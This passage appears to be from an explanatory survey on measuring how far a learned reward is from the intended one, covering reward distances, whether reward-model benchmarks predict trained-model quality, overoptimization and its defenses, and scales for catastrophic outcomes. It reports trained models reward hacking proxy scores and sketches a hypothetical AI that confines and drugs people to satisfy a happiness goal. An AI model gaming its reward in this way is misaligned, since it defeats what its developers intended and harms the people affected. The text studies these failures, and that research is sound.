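for a constant $U$ that doesn't depend on the rewards. The left side is the true loss from switching to $\pi_2$, and the bracket is the whole range from the worst policy to the best. A small distance therefore means that nothing the learned reward counts as an improvement can cost more than a small share of what is at stake.

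The other bound is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. For another positive constant $L$, there is always some pair of policies where switching from one to the other does not decrease the learned reward but causes a true loss of at least $L \cdot d(R_1,R_2)$ times the same range.

Even a crude distance can provide an upper bound on loss. For example, a distance that is 0 for reward functions that rank all policies identically and 1 for all others provides one, because no loss can exceed the gap between the best and worst policies. But it assigns a slightly wrong reward function the same distance as a reversed one. Requiring a lower bound as well rules out such measures, because the possible loss must then be at least proportional to the distance. Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two distances with both bounds are the same up to constant factors, so they expect no fundamentally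 better measure of this kind.

The constants still matter. In the example with four options, a STARC metric can give option 4 a weight of 0.0001. The distance is then about 0.16 out of 2, while an optimizer loses the entire range, so $U$ has to be at least 6. Smaller weights require a larger $U$. STARC's theorems hold for every choice of weights, but the distance means little without the constants that go with it.

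The lower bound also doesn't imply that optimizing the learned reward does harm. If the two columns of the example are swapped, the true rewards are 0, 1, 2, 3 and the learned ones are 0, 1, 2, −10. All of these distances are symmetric, so they don't change. But the optimizer now picks option 3 and loses only 1 of the possible 3. The lower bound refers to a different pair of policies, such as one that picks option 4 and one that picks option 1. Moving from the first to the second raises the learned reward and lowers the true reward by its whole range, but a strong optimizer would never stop at option 1. A learned goal that undervalues something good does much less damage here than one that overvalues something terrible, and no symmetric distance can reflect that difference.

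### Where EPIC and STARC disagree

Skalse and colleagues criticize EPIC for comparing the loss with the size of the rewards rather than with how much the choice can change them. Suppose someone chooses red or blue, and a fair coin then adds or subtracts 100 regardless of the choice. One reward function also gives 1 for red and −1 for blue, while another gives the reverse, so the two functions recommend opposite choices.

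| Result | One reward function | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Red, heads | 101 | 99 |
| Red, tails | −99 | −101 |
| Blue, heads | 99 | 101 |
| Blue, tails | −101 | −99 |

With equal weights, the correlation is $9{,}999/10{,}001 \approx 0.9998$, so the EPIC distance is 0.01. STARC averages over the coin before comparing, which leaves rewards of 1 and −1 for the two choices under one function and −1 and 1 under the other, so the STARC distance is the largest possible. EPIC's regret bound still holds because a loss of 2 is small next to rewards of about 100, even though no choice can affect the 100. Skalse and colleagues prove that in every environment, some reward functions have an EPIC distance this small and still rank the policies in opposite order.

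EPIC can also assign a positive distance to reward functions that rank policies identically. For example, if two reward functions each give a positive reward for the same action and zero for everything else, both rank policies by how often they take that action. Their EPIC distance can still be positive if they distribute the reward differently among the action's possible results.

The difference is large in the three-state world of Marklund and colleagues. The true rewards were 0, −1 and 200, and a proxy that changed only the −1, at the instrumental goal, to 10 led to the worst possible result. If all three states have equal weight, the EPIC distance between these rewards is 0.024. With a discount of 0.99 and a random policy for $\pi$, half the STARC distance is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. The EPIC distance is small because the two lists of rewards look alike. The STARC distance is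 large because it accounts for how rarely the agent can get to the state worth 200. Most of what the agent can influence is whether it stays at the instrumental goal, which the true reward penalizes and the proxy rewards.

EPIC deliberately ignores the environment, however, because its designers wanted a distance that remains valid when the environment changes. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If each action moved the agent to a random state, all policies would be equally good, so no reward could lead to regret. A fixed environment can also hide differences between rewards. In one of their examples, two grid-world rewards lead to the same best route as long as every step goes where the agent intends, but if the ground is slippery, one of them favors a detour away from a cliff. The EPIC distance between these two rewards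 is 0.27.

STARC can miss such differences completely. Skalse and Abate's two reward functions for a slippery grid have the same average there, so their STARC distance is 0, although they disagree about moving right once the ground is dry. Skalse and colleagues reply that anyone who wants to use a reward in a new environment can recalculate the distance there. This works if developers know what the new environment will be like.

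### How well the distances predict losses

Skalse and colleagues tested the distances in many random environments with 32 states and four actions. They measured how well 223 distances correlated with regret across 49,152 pairs of random reward functions. They defined regret more narrowly here than in the theorems, considering only the best policy for each reward.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
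|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, straight-line length | 0.856 |
| STARC, sum of absolute values as length | 0.873 |

STARC's way of adjusting rewards beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 otherwise identical combinations. The choice of length also mattered. With EPIC's adjustment, measuring length by only the largest difference lowered the correlation from 0.778 to 0.052.

A correlation of 0.856 means that the distance accounts for roughly three quarters of the variation in regret. This makes it useful for comparing methods, but an individual pair of reward functions can still have a small distance and a large loss. Random environments are also unlikely to contain many traps like the mirage, which someone designed to be hard to find.

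In larger environments, researchers have to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimates can be poor. Skalse and colleagues tried this with hand-written rewards in Reacher. They estimated a distance of 0.90, instead of the correct 0, for a reward that differed from the true one only by adding reward that is later taken back. For the reverse of the true reward, they estimated 1.71 instead of 2. A reward with a second, less valuable target and a random reward fell in between, at 1.26 and 1.38. The order was as expected, but someone who measured 0.9 for an unfamiliar reward couldn't tell whether the correct distance was 0.

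### Missing data and distances for a purpose

Researchers often have only a record of the transitions an agent made. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of these transitions. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) argue that EPIC and DARD make large errors with such records because their averages rely on the missing transitions. Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) adds more averages to the adjustment so that it depends less on which transitions the record contains.

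They also object that STARC requires the values $V^{\pi}$. Calculating these takes many rounds of updates and can require about as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid. The objection is reasonable for large environments, but STARC relies on those values to account for what an agent can achieve.

Nyanhongo and colleagues tested SRRD in seven settings, from grid worlds to the strategy game StarCraft II. In one experiment, they inferred reward functions from the behavior of different agents and used each distance to sort the reward functions by agent. They report that SRRD was better than the other distances at placing rewards from the same agent close together. This shows that a distance can tell agents apart, but not that it can predict how much harm a wrong reward would do.

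*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) starts from how the reward will be used. If it will be used to plan in a known environment, the difference between two rewards can be measured by the loss it causes there. Some of these measures are not distances in the mathematical sense, which must be the same in both directions. That may be an advantage, since the true loss in the four-option example is 12 in one direction and 1 in the other.

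### When nobody has the true reward

All of these distances need the intended reward function as one of their two inputs. Experimenters have it because they wrote it, but developers who train a system to be helpful don't have it, which is why they use learned rewards.

Gleave and colleagues suggest two partial solutions. The first is for benchmark designers to carefully train a substitute for the true reward on a large set of human data. If the substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward, then any learned reward within 0.1 of the substitute is within 0.15 of the true reward, because EPIC obeys the triangle inequality. But somebody still has to establish that the substitute is that close. The second is to train many rewards with different methods and data and see which ones end up close together, since a larger cluster is more likely to be right. This would help against random errors, but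 not if all the rewards come from people who share a weakness, such as a liking for confident answers, because the rewards would then cluster around the same mistake.

Even a perfectly accurate distance between reward functions may not show how the trained system behaves. In Gleave and colleagues' maze experiments, two rewards inferred from an expert were far from the true reward, and new agents trained on them learned bad policies. But the method that inferred these rewards had also trained a policy alongside each one, and those policies scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. The rewards were apparently reasonable along the routes these policies took and wrong elsewhere. The quality of the policies was therefore a poor guide to the quality of the rewards, and vice versa.

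A trained network also might not contain a reward function. Researchers can infer one that fits its behavior, but the result depends on what they assume about how the network turns goals into actions. This dependence matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the system is aiming for. Skalse and Abate note that it matters little for imitating the behavior, because the inferred reward then only has to produce the right actions.

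If researchers compare the training reward, rather than the agent's learned goal, with the intended reward, they may be measuring the wrong distance. The agent that ran past the coin was trained on exactly the intended reward, so EPIC, DARD and STARC would all give a distance of zero between the training and intended rewards.

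## Whether reward-model scores predict results after training

Developers of language models don't have the intended reward function, so they can't use EPIC or STARC to check a reward model. Instead, they usually measure how often the reward model agrees with people about which of two answers is better. But they want to know how good a language model will be after they optimize it against that reward model.

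### From comparisons to a score

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has marked the better one. It gives each answer a number $r$, and training adjusts these numbers until the formula

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

fits people's choices as well as possible. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance that a person picks A, and a lead of 3 points to 95%.

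A reward model's *accuracy* is the share of new pairs of answers that it ranks as people did. *RewardBench* (2024), an early and widely used benchmark, measures accuracy on prompts with one chosen and one rejected answer, so random guessing scores 50%. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10.

Developers can then use the reward model in two main ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes $n$ answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the score serves as the reward.

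### True quality rises, then falls

Asking people to judge every answer is an expensive way to measure how optimization affects true quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and check proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

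The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This decline is *overoptimization*. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly errors reduce them. Both differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, with height $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$.

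With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at a divergence of 6.25. The divergence of best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. If a better reward model halves $\beta$, the peak is twice as high, and reaching it takes about 200 billion answers per prompt. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore make overoptimization by best-of-n practically impossible.

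In the experiments, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones made no difference. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, still fit at 60,000.

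In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons seemed to withstand optimization about equally well, whether that error was due to their size or their training data. This is the most encouraging evidence that scores predict results, but the researchers call it weak. All the reward models also came from one family and learned from the same gold model.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a small proxy scored highest out of 10 was a sponge. Out of 100, it was a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge but a below-average gold score. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored even higher than the sponge.

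Two other results complicate the use of KL divergence as a measure of optimization pressure. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n for the same gain, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. A language model with 6 billion parameters also reached its peak at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, although one might expect a larger model to exploit the proxy sooner. The researchers compared only these two sizes.

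*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also describes methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. In those methods, correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline from overoptimization and may have made it worse.

None of this includes errors that people make in their labels, such as rewarding flattery, because the gold model defines true quality here.

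### How much optimization the data can support

The 2022 experiments didn't produce a clear formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified world in which the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true quality is at most

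$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason for the second term is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and reveal nothing about any others. No method can do better than pick the best of the relevant answers among them.

If $p = 1$, the limit from the data is $3.9\sigma$ for 1,000 comparisons and $5.4\sigma$ for a million, so a thousand times as much feedback raises the limit by only 38%. This also means developers should let the divergence grow only with the logarithm of the data, since optimizing further gains nothing and risks exploiting errors.

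To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, even when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fit about as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but the diminishing returns are clear. The experiment selected or reweighted finished answers rather than training a language model. It also used the gold score to choose the best number of candidates, and developers don't have a gold score in practice.

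### Benchmarks checked against trained models

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes instead of a gold model. They chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. For each of 8,000 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers, and each reward model picked the best one and a worse one. They then trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

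A reward model's accuracy on earlier Chatbot Arena votes predicted the final ranking best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, such as math or coding. They suspect that training exploits any area where the reward model is weak. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results.

These correlations are imprecise. With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. All nine were also near the top of RewardBench, and a test that separates good from bad reward models may fail to rank the good ones. Both the predictor and the result come from votes on the same site, so the study shows that a reward model's agreement with voters predicts how much voters approve of the trained model's answers. It doesn't measure whether the answers benefited anyone.

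The gains were also small. Four of the nine trained models ended slightly below the original Llama, though within the margin of error. The best would beat the original in about 55% of comparisons. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-ranked model of the nine.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts, most of them new questions from real users. On most tasks, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The researchers then tested whether scores on the benchmark predict results in both main uses of reward models.

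Reward models' benchmark scores predicted well how good the models were at selecting answers. One study used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven tests of skills such as math and coding, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' benchmark scores. But picking from 16 answers is weak optimization, with a KL divergence of only about 1.8 nats from the original model.

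For reinforcement learning, they trained the model Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 different reward models. It scored 54.1 on average before training.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Score with best of 16 | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from Tulu's own family, with matching training prompts | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Five from a different model or with different prompts | 65.8 to 72.6 | 49.2 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 58.5 |
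| Three that were deliberately bad | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

The last two columns average different sets of tests, so only the numbers within a column are comparable.

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the trained model's score is 0.72. Without the three bad reward models, it is −0.72. The benchmark can therefore identify a terrible reward model, but among the other 14, higher benchmark scores went with worse results after training. The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at picking from 16 answers, yet training with it raised Tulu's score by only 0.4 points.

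The negative correlation mostly reflects the difference between the first two groups. Within the first group, benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points and results by about one. Results depended on whether the reward model fit the language model, and even a small mismatch could hurt them. The three highest-scoring reward models were built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a good reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the highest-scoring one. Their study is less informative about overoptimization, because they reported the best point in each training run and not what happened afterwards.

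### Accurate scores that barely differ

An accurate reward model can fail in training because it gives nearly the same score to everything the language model writes. Suppose the language model gives three answers to a prompt equally often, and developers can choose between two reward models.

| Answer | True quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Decent | 0.5 | 0.51 | 1 |
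| Excellent | 1 | 0.52 | 0.8 |

Reward model A ranks every pair correctly, while B gets one of the three pairs wrong. A is better for best-of-n because it always picks the best answer available. But reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its score is above the current average. Under A, the excellent answer is only 0.01 above average, so training changes almost nothing. At the start of training, true quality rises 40 times as fast under B.

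If training continues long enough, B leads to a model that always gives the decent answer, which has a true quality of 0.5, the same as the model's average before training. A eventually leads to the excellent answer. Which one is better depends on how long the developers train the model.

Multiplying A's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example. But in practice, a reward model may use most of its scale for answers the language model never gives, such as gibberish, and it still would after all reward models were rescaled to the same overall range.

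Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove the general result in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They measure spread by the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the language model's own outputs. However accurate the reward model is, the time needed to improve true quality by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. Because the variance depends on what the language model writes, a reward model can work well for one language model and badly for another.

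The experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and treated another reward model's scores as the true measure of quality. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of Pythia's answers and answers from a public dataset. A sixth used the true scores, compressed so that the gaps between answers were smaller but their ranking was the same.

| Reward model | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on the public collection | Variance on Pythia's answers |
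|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% Pythia prompts | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Compressed true reward | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

True quality improved much more slowly with the compressed reward than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true quality was 0.83 for variance and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with the gain, but this partly reflects the artificial compressed reward, and Razin and colleagues say the sign can differ for other sets of reward models. With longer training, true quality leveled off sooner under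 an imperfect reward model and sometimes fell.

The two accuracy columns also show that a benchmark made from the public collection would rank the 0% reward model first among the five, even though that model is the least accurate of the five on Pythia's own outputs. Models trained with reward models like this one learned poorly and tended to reward hack.

High variance doesn't guarantee a good result either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but its low accuracy kept those gains from carrying over to true quality.

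### Defenses against overoptimization

The simplest defense is to stop training when true quality peaks. But developers usually see only the proxy score, which keeps rising after true quality starts to fall, so they need fresh human judgments to notice the decline. In the 2022 experiments, penalizing KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, though the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings. The penalty can also fail entirely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

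Developers can also retrain the reward model during training, using new comparisons of the language model's latest answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* estimates the benefit. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, and both coefficients stay the same, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

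The last term is the benefit of retraining. Going from one round to four adds $1.4\beta d$, and going from four to sixteen adds the same amount. The researchers did not test this prediction. New comparisons also can't correct mistakes that the human raters make consistently.

Other methods try to detect where the reward model is unreliable. Some subtract an estimate of its uncertainty from the reward. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), these methods have strong theoretical guarantees but are rarely practical. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a version that uses the reward model's activations to check whether a new answer resembles the reward model's training data.

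An *ensemble* combines several reward models, for example by using the lowest of their scores. Suppose each of five reward models overrates a particular kind of bad answer 1% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five overrate the same answer once in 10 billion cases. If all five share a tenth of their mistakes, this happens about once in 1,000 cases. Real reward models do share mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles resist reward hacking better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differ only in the last stage of training, but that even separately pretrained ensembles don't eliminate it.

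### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy also doesn't measure how bad a mistake is, so a reward model with high accuracy can still have rare traps like those of proxy B. If a reward model ranks 1,000 answers to a prompt correctly except that it gives the worst one the highest score, its accuracy on pairs of answers is still 99.8%.

Developers can look for such errors by using the reward model to choose from more and more candidate answers. Frick and colleagues did this with up to 32 answers per question, using questions whose answers a program can check. On programming tasks, many reward models picked worse answers as the number of candidates grew. This measure didn't predict the researchers' DPO results better than accuracy did, perhaps because DPO learns from a fixed set of answers. The researchers expect it to be more useful for methods with a higher risk of overoptimization.

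Before training, a developer should measure the reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores on the language model's own answers, and check for rare but large scoring errors. A reward model that passes these tests can still fail later, because training changes what the language model writes. The developer should therefore repeat the tests during training and have people judge some of the highest-scoring new answers.

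## How large a loss counts as far

When human judges report that a model's answers have got worse, the developer still has to decide whether the loss is an annoyance or a disaster. That requires a scale with fixed reference points, and the developer's conclusion can depend on which points are chosen.

### Measuring from the best and the worst

Suppose a family has $100,000 in savings and hires an adviser to invest it. The best possible investments would turn it into $1 million, and a malicious adviser could leave the family $1 million in debt. A cautious adviser would leave them with $150,000, while a reckless one would lose everything.

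Regret measures the distance from the best result, so it is $850,000 for the cautious adviser and $1 million for the reckless one. Both numbers look terrible, although the cautious adviser made the family richer. Some researchers divide regret by the whole range from worst to best,

$$\frac{V^{+} - V}{V^{+} - V^{-}}$$

where $V$ is the value achieved, $V^{+}$ the best possible value and $V^{-}$ the worst. This gives 0.425 for the cautious adviser and 0.5 for the reckless one, so a family that has lost everything is only halfway down the scale. If new kinds of investment stretched the range to $10 million in both directions, the numbers would be 0.4925 and 0.5, although the family would have exactly as much money as before in either case. The more an agent could achieve or destroy, the less this measure distinguishes ordinary gains from ordinary ruin.

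Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to both reference points. A result far below the best can still be an improvement. The worst case describes an agent that deliberately works against people, whereas the usual worry is an agent that does harm as a byproduct of pursuing something else. Marklund et al. compare such harm to people cutting down a rainforest, which is catastrophic for the animals but arguably much better for them than deliberate torture.

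### Baseline and orthogonal value

They propose two other fixed points. The *baseline value* is what the designers can expect if they deploy no agent and the world continues from its present state. Any result below it is harmful. The scale also needs a second, lower point, because a robot that knocks over a vase produces a result below the baseline without causing a catastrophe.

The *orthogonal value* is what the designers can expect from a simple course of events that has nothing to do with their preferences. The actual world suits people quite well, because they have shaped it, they keep improving it, and they evolved to live in it, for example by breathing its oxygen. An orthogonal course of events has none of these advantages. In symbols,

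$$V^{\emptyset} = \mathbb{E}\left[r^*_\gamma(H^{\emptyset})\right] \qquad V^{\perp} = \mathbb{E}\left[r^*_\gamma(H^{\perp})\right]$$

where $r^*_\gamma(H)$ is the total reward of a course of events $H$ by the designers' preferences, with later rewards counting for less. $H^{\emptyset}$ is what happens without the agent. $H^{\perp}$ is independent of the preferences, and of all such courses of events it has the probabilities that the shortest computer program can describe.

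For any $\eta$ between 0 and 1, a performance $V$ is *η-catastrophic* if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta) V^{\emptyset}$$

The largest $\eta$ for which this holds is $(V^{\emptyset} - V)/(V^{\emptyset} - V^{\perp})$, the drop from the baseline to $V$ as a fraction of the drop from the baseline to the orthogonal value. For the family, the baseline is $100,000 if they would otherwise leave their savings alone, and an empty account can stand in for the orthogonal value. An adviser who loses $5,000 is then 0.05-catastrophic, and one who loses everything is 1-catastrophic. The cautious adviser did no harm. These numbers don't depend on how much money a genius could have made.

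### A grid and a city

Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a small artificial world, a 48-by-48 grid whose edges wrap around. One random square $S^+$ is the most desirable, and another random square $S^-$ is the least. The reward for being on square $s$ is

$$r^*(s) = e^{-d(S^+,s)^2/50} - e^{-d(S^-,s)^2/50}$$

where $d$ is the number of steps between two squares. People have already improved this world, so it probably starts fairly close to $S^+$. Without an agent, it moves one step closer 80% of the time and otherwise stays put. Each time step counts for 90% as much as the one before.

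$S^+$ and $S^-$ are equally likely to be anywhere, so a square chosen without regard to them has an expected reward of zero. The orthogonal value is therefore zero. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favorable starting square and 3.7 from the improvements people would later make.

An agent that froze this world on its starting square would destroy nothing, but it would achieve only 4.1, which makes it 0.47-catastrophic. The scale therefore measures lost progress as well as destruction. In a world that was improving quickly, stagnation alone could count as a severe catastrophe.

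A bad square on a grid isn't a catastrophe in any ordinary sense, so Marklund and colleagues also discuss Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks. In their example, a player has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion cells, each of which can hold one of 440 kinds of block. In the programming language Python, 12 symbols plus some standard wording are enough to describe a world in which every cell is random, and another short program describes a world of only air. Neither world contains a city, so the player would lose everything they had built if the result were as bad as either.

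A program describing a beautiful park would almost certainly need more than 12 symbols. So would a program describing the world this player most detests, which for someone with a spider phobia might be a city of buildings shaped like giant spiders. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline but far above the worst case. This argument is informal but convincing for this game.

### Where the scale stops working

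The scale ends at the orthogonal value, so an adviser who leaves the family $1 million in debt is 1-catastrophic, just like one who only empties the account. Removing the limit on $\eta$ would be an easy way to extend the scale, and the formula would then give 11 for the debt.

The limit matters little when an AI's goal has nothing to do with people, but it matters more when the goal is conceptually close to the intended one, because such an AI has reasons to keep people around. The hypothetical AI that locks everyone in a cell and drugs them does this because its goal is about human happiness, and the result may be worse than a world without people. A conceptually close goal could therefore lead to a worse outcome than an unrelated one, and this definition would not distinguish the two outcomes.

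The values are also averages over everything the designers don't know about the world and about their own preferences, which they could in principle write down exactly but haven't yet. Marklund and colleagues use the designers' uncertainty rather than the agent's because the agent's beliefs are part of what they want to evaluate.

The definition therefore rates a way of building agents rather than an individual agent. Suppose a firm's advisers leave nine families out of ten with $150,000 and the tenth with nothing. The average is $135,000, which is above the baseline, so under the definition the firm's method is not catastrophic to any degree. A regulator who cares about the tenth family would have to look at the individual results.

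The assumed uncertainty also affects the orthogonal value. If the grid's designers knew where $S^+$ was, no uncertainty would remain, so every fixed square would count as independent of their preferences. The orthogonal value would then depend only on which square has the shortest description, and that square could be $S^+$.

The definition makes sense only if the baseline exceeds the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues expect this to hold in realistic cases but describe a contrived exception, in which the world starts near $S^-$ and people keep making it worse. They also concede that someone could invent a programming language in which the best possible city has the shortest description. They consider such languages pathological and leave open why very simple states in ordinary languages are so rarely desirable.

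An earlier version of their definition used the outcome that a maximally competent agent would produce if its goal were unrelated to human preferences. They abandoned it because it relied on assumptions about what such an agent would do. The final version describes a catastrophe without assuming that wrong goals lead to one, so anyone who believes they do must argue for that separately.

### Measuring against the best feasible future

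An AI could leave people better off than they would have been without it and still deprive them of most of what they could have had. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organization Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) use a scale that can measure this loss. Extinction has a value of 0, and the best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. A *near-best* future, or eutopia, has a value of at least 0.9, and a *mostly-great* future at least 0.5. A future has a value of 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction.

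It isn't obvious that most futures score low under this definition. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives with hardly any suffering. It concedes that intuition strongly favors the certainty of this future over a 10% chance of the best one and a 90% chance of extinction. If that intuition is right, the common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.1, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the intuition is wrong.

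They argue in part that a single flaw may remove most of a future's value. A rich and peaceful civilization could still mistreat digital minds, misunderstand what makes a life go well, or have far too few people or far too many. Their toy model treats the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth $2^{-5} \approx 0.03$. The best feasible future, taken as the 99.99th percentile, is worth about 0.64. A mostly-great future must be worth at least half of that, or 0.32, and only about 0.6% of futures are. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth is worth 0.066, about a tenth of the best feasible one.

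The rest of the case concerns resources. People could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so if twice as many flourishing lives are twice as good, a perfect society that fills only the Milky Way achieves one part in 20 billion of what is possible. This conclusion can be avoided if value has an upper limit. But if the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilizations, humanity's share of the flourishing lives is so small that doubling their number still roughly doubles the value humanity adds.

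A limit on humanity's own contribution makes mostly-great futures easy to reach only if one subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. Suppose instead that good and bad are limited separately. If one star system of happy people is enough for half the maximum, and suffering counts in the same way, then a single star system of suffering in a civilization spread over $10^{22}$ stars cancels at least half the maximum, however much happiness there is elsewhere. But if one subtracts first, and a million galaxies of suffering exactly balance the happiness elsewhere, adding one happy star system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one.

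This shows that it is hard to build a tidy theory on which the common-sense utopia scores well. It is weaker evidence against the intuition itself, because the rival theories have strange consequences too. If value grows in proportion to resources, even a 1% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. According to Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, MacAskill has since made a case for "saturationism", on which welfare stops adding value once enough similar lives exist. A small, happy civilization might then be much closer in value to the best one, though a larger and more varied one could still be far better.

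In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reader objected that the essay series leaves out futures with negative value. Moorhouse agreed, saying that he and MacAskill had wanted a more focused argument about improving good futures. The omission affects the toy model, where no product can fall below zero, so even the worst mistake loses only what the future might have been worth.

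The model also draws its factors at random, as if nobody were trying to get them right. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* warns against concluding that mostly-great futures are unlikely. It points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers try to build them. An AI whose learned goal omits one of the factors would not be trying to get that factor right.

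### A safe and comfortable future on both scales

Suppose an AI learns the goal of keeping people safe and comfortable. It brings about something like the common-sense utopia, but nobody ever settles beyond the solar system. As an illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 on a view with an upper limit on value, which makes it mostly great but not near-best, and 0.0001 on a view without a limit.

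On the view without a limit, this future is about as far from the best one as extinction is. Its score on the scale of Marklund and colleagues depends on what people would have achieved without the AI. The table assumes that the orthogonal value is zero, the same as extinction's.

| Future without the AI | Baseline value | Degree of catastrophe | Share of the best feasible value |
|---|---|---|---|
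| People stay in the solar system, with a tenth of the value | 0.00001 | None, ten times better than the baseline | 0.01% |
| The same, but with a 1% chance of the best feasible future | About 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01% |

In the top row, the learned goal is near by one measure and far by the other, although the preferences are the same. In the bottom row, it is far by both, because the AI has removed a small chance of an enormously valuable outcome. The baseline may be very hard to estimate in practice, since it requires forecasting how history would go without the AI.

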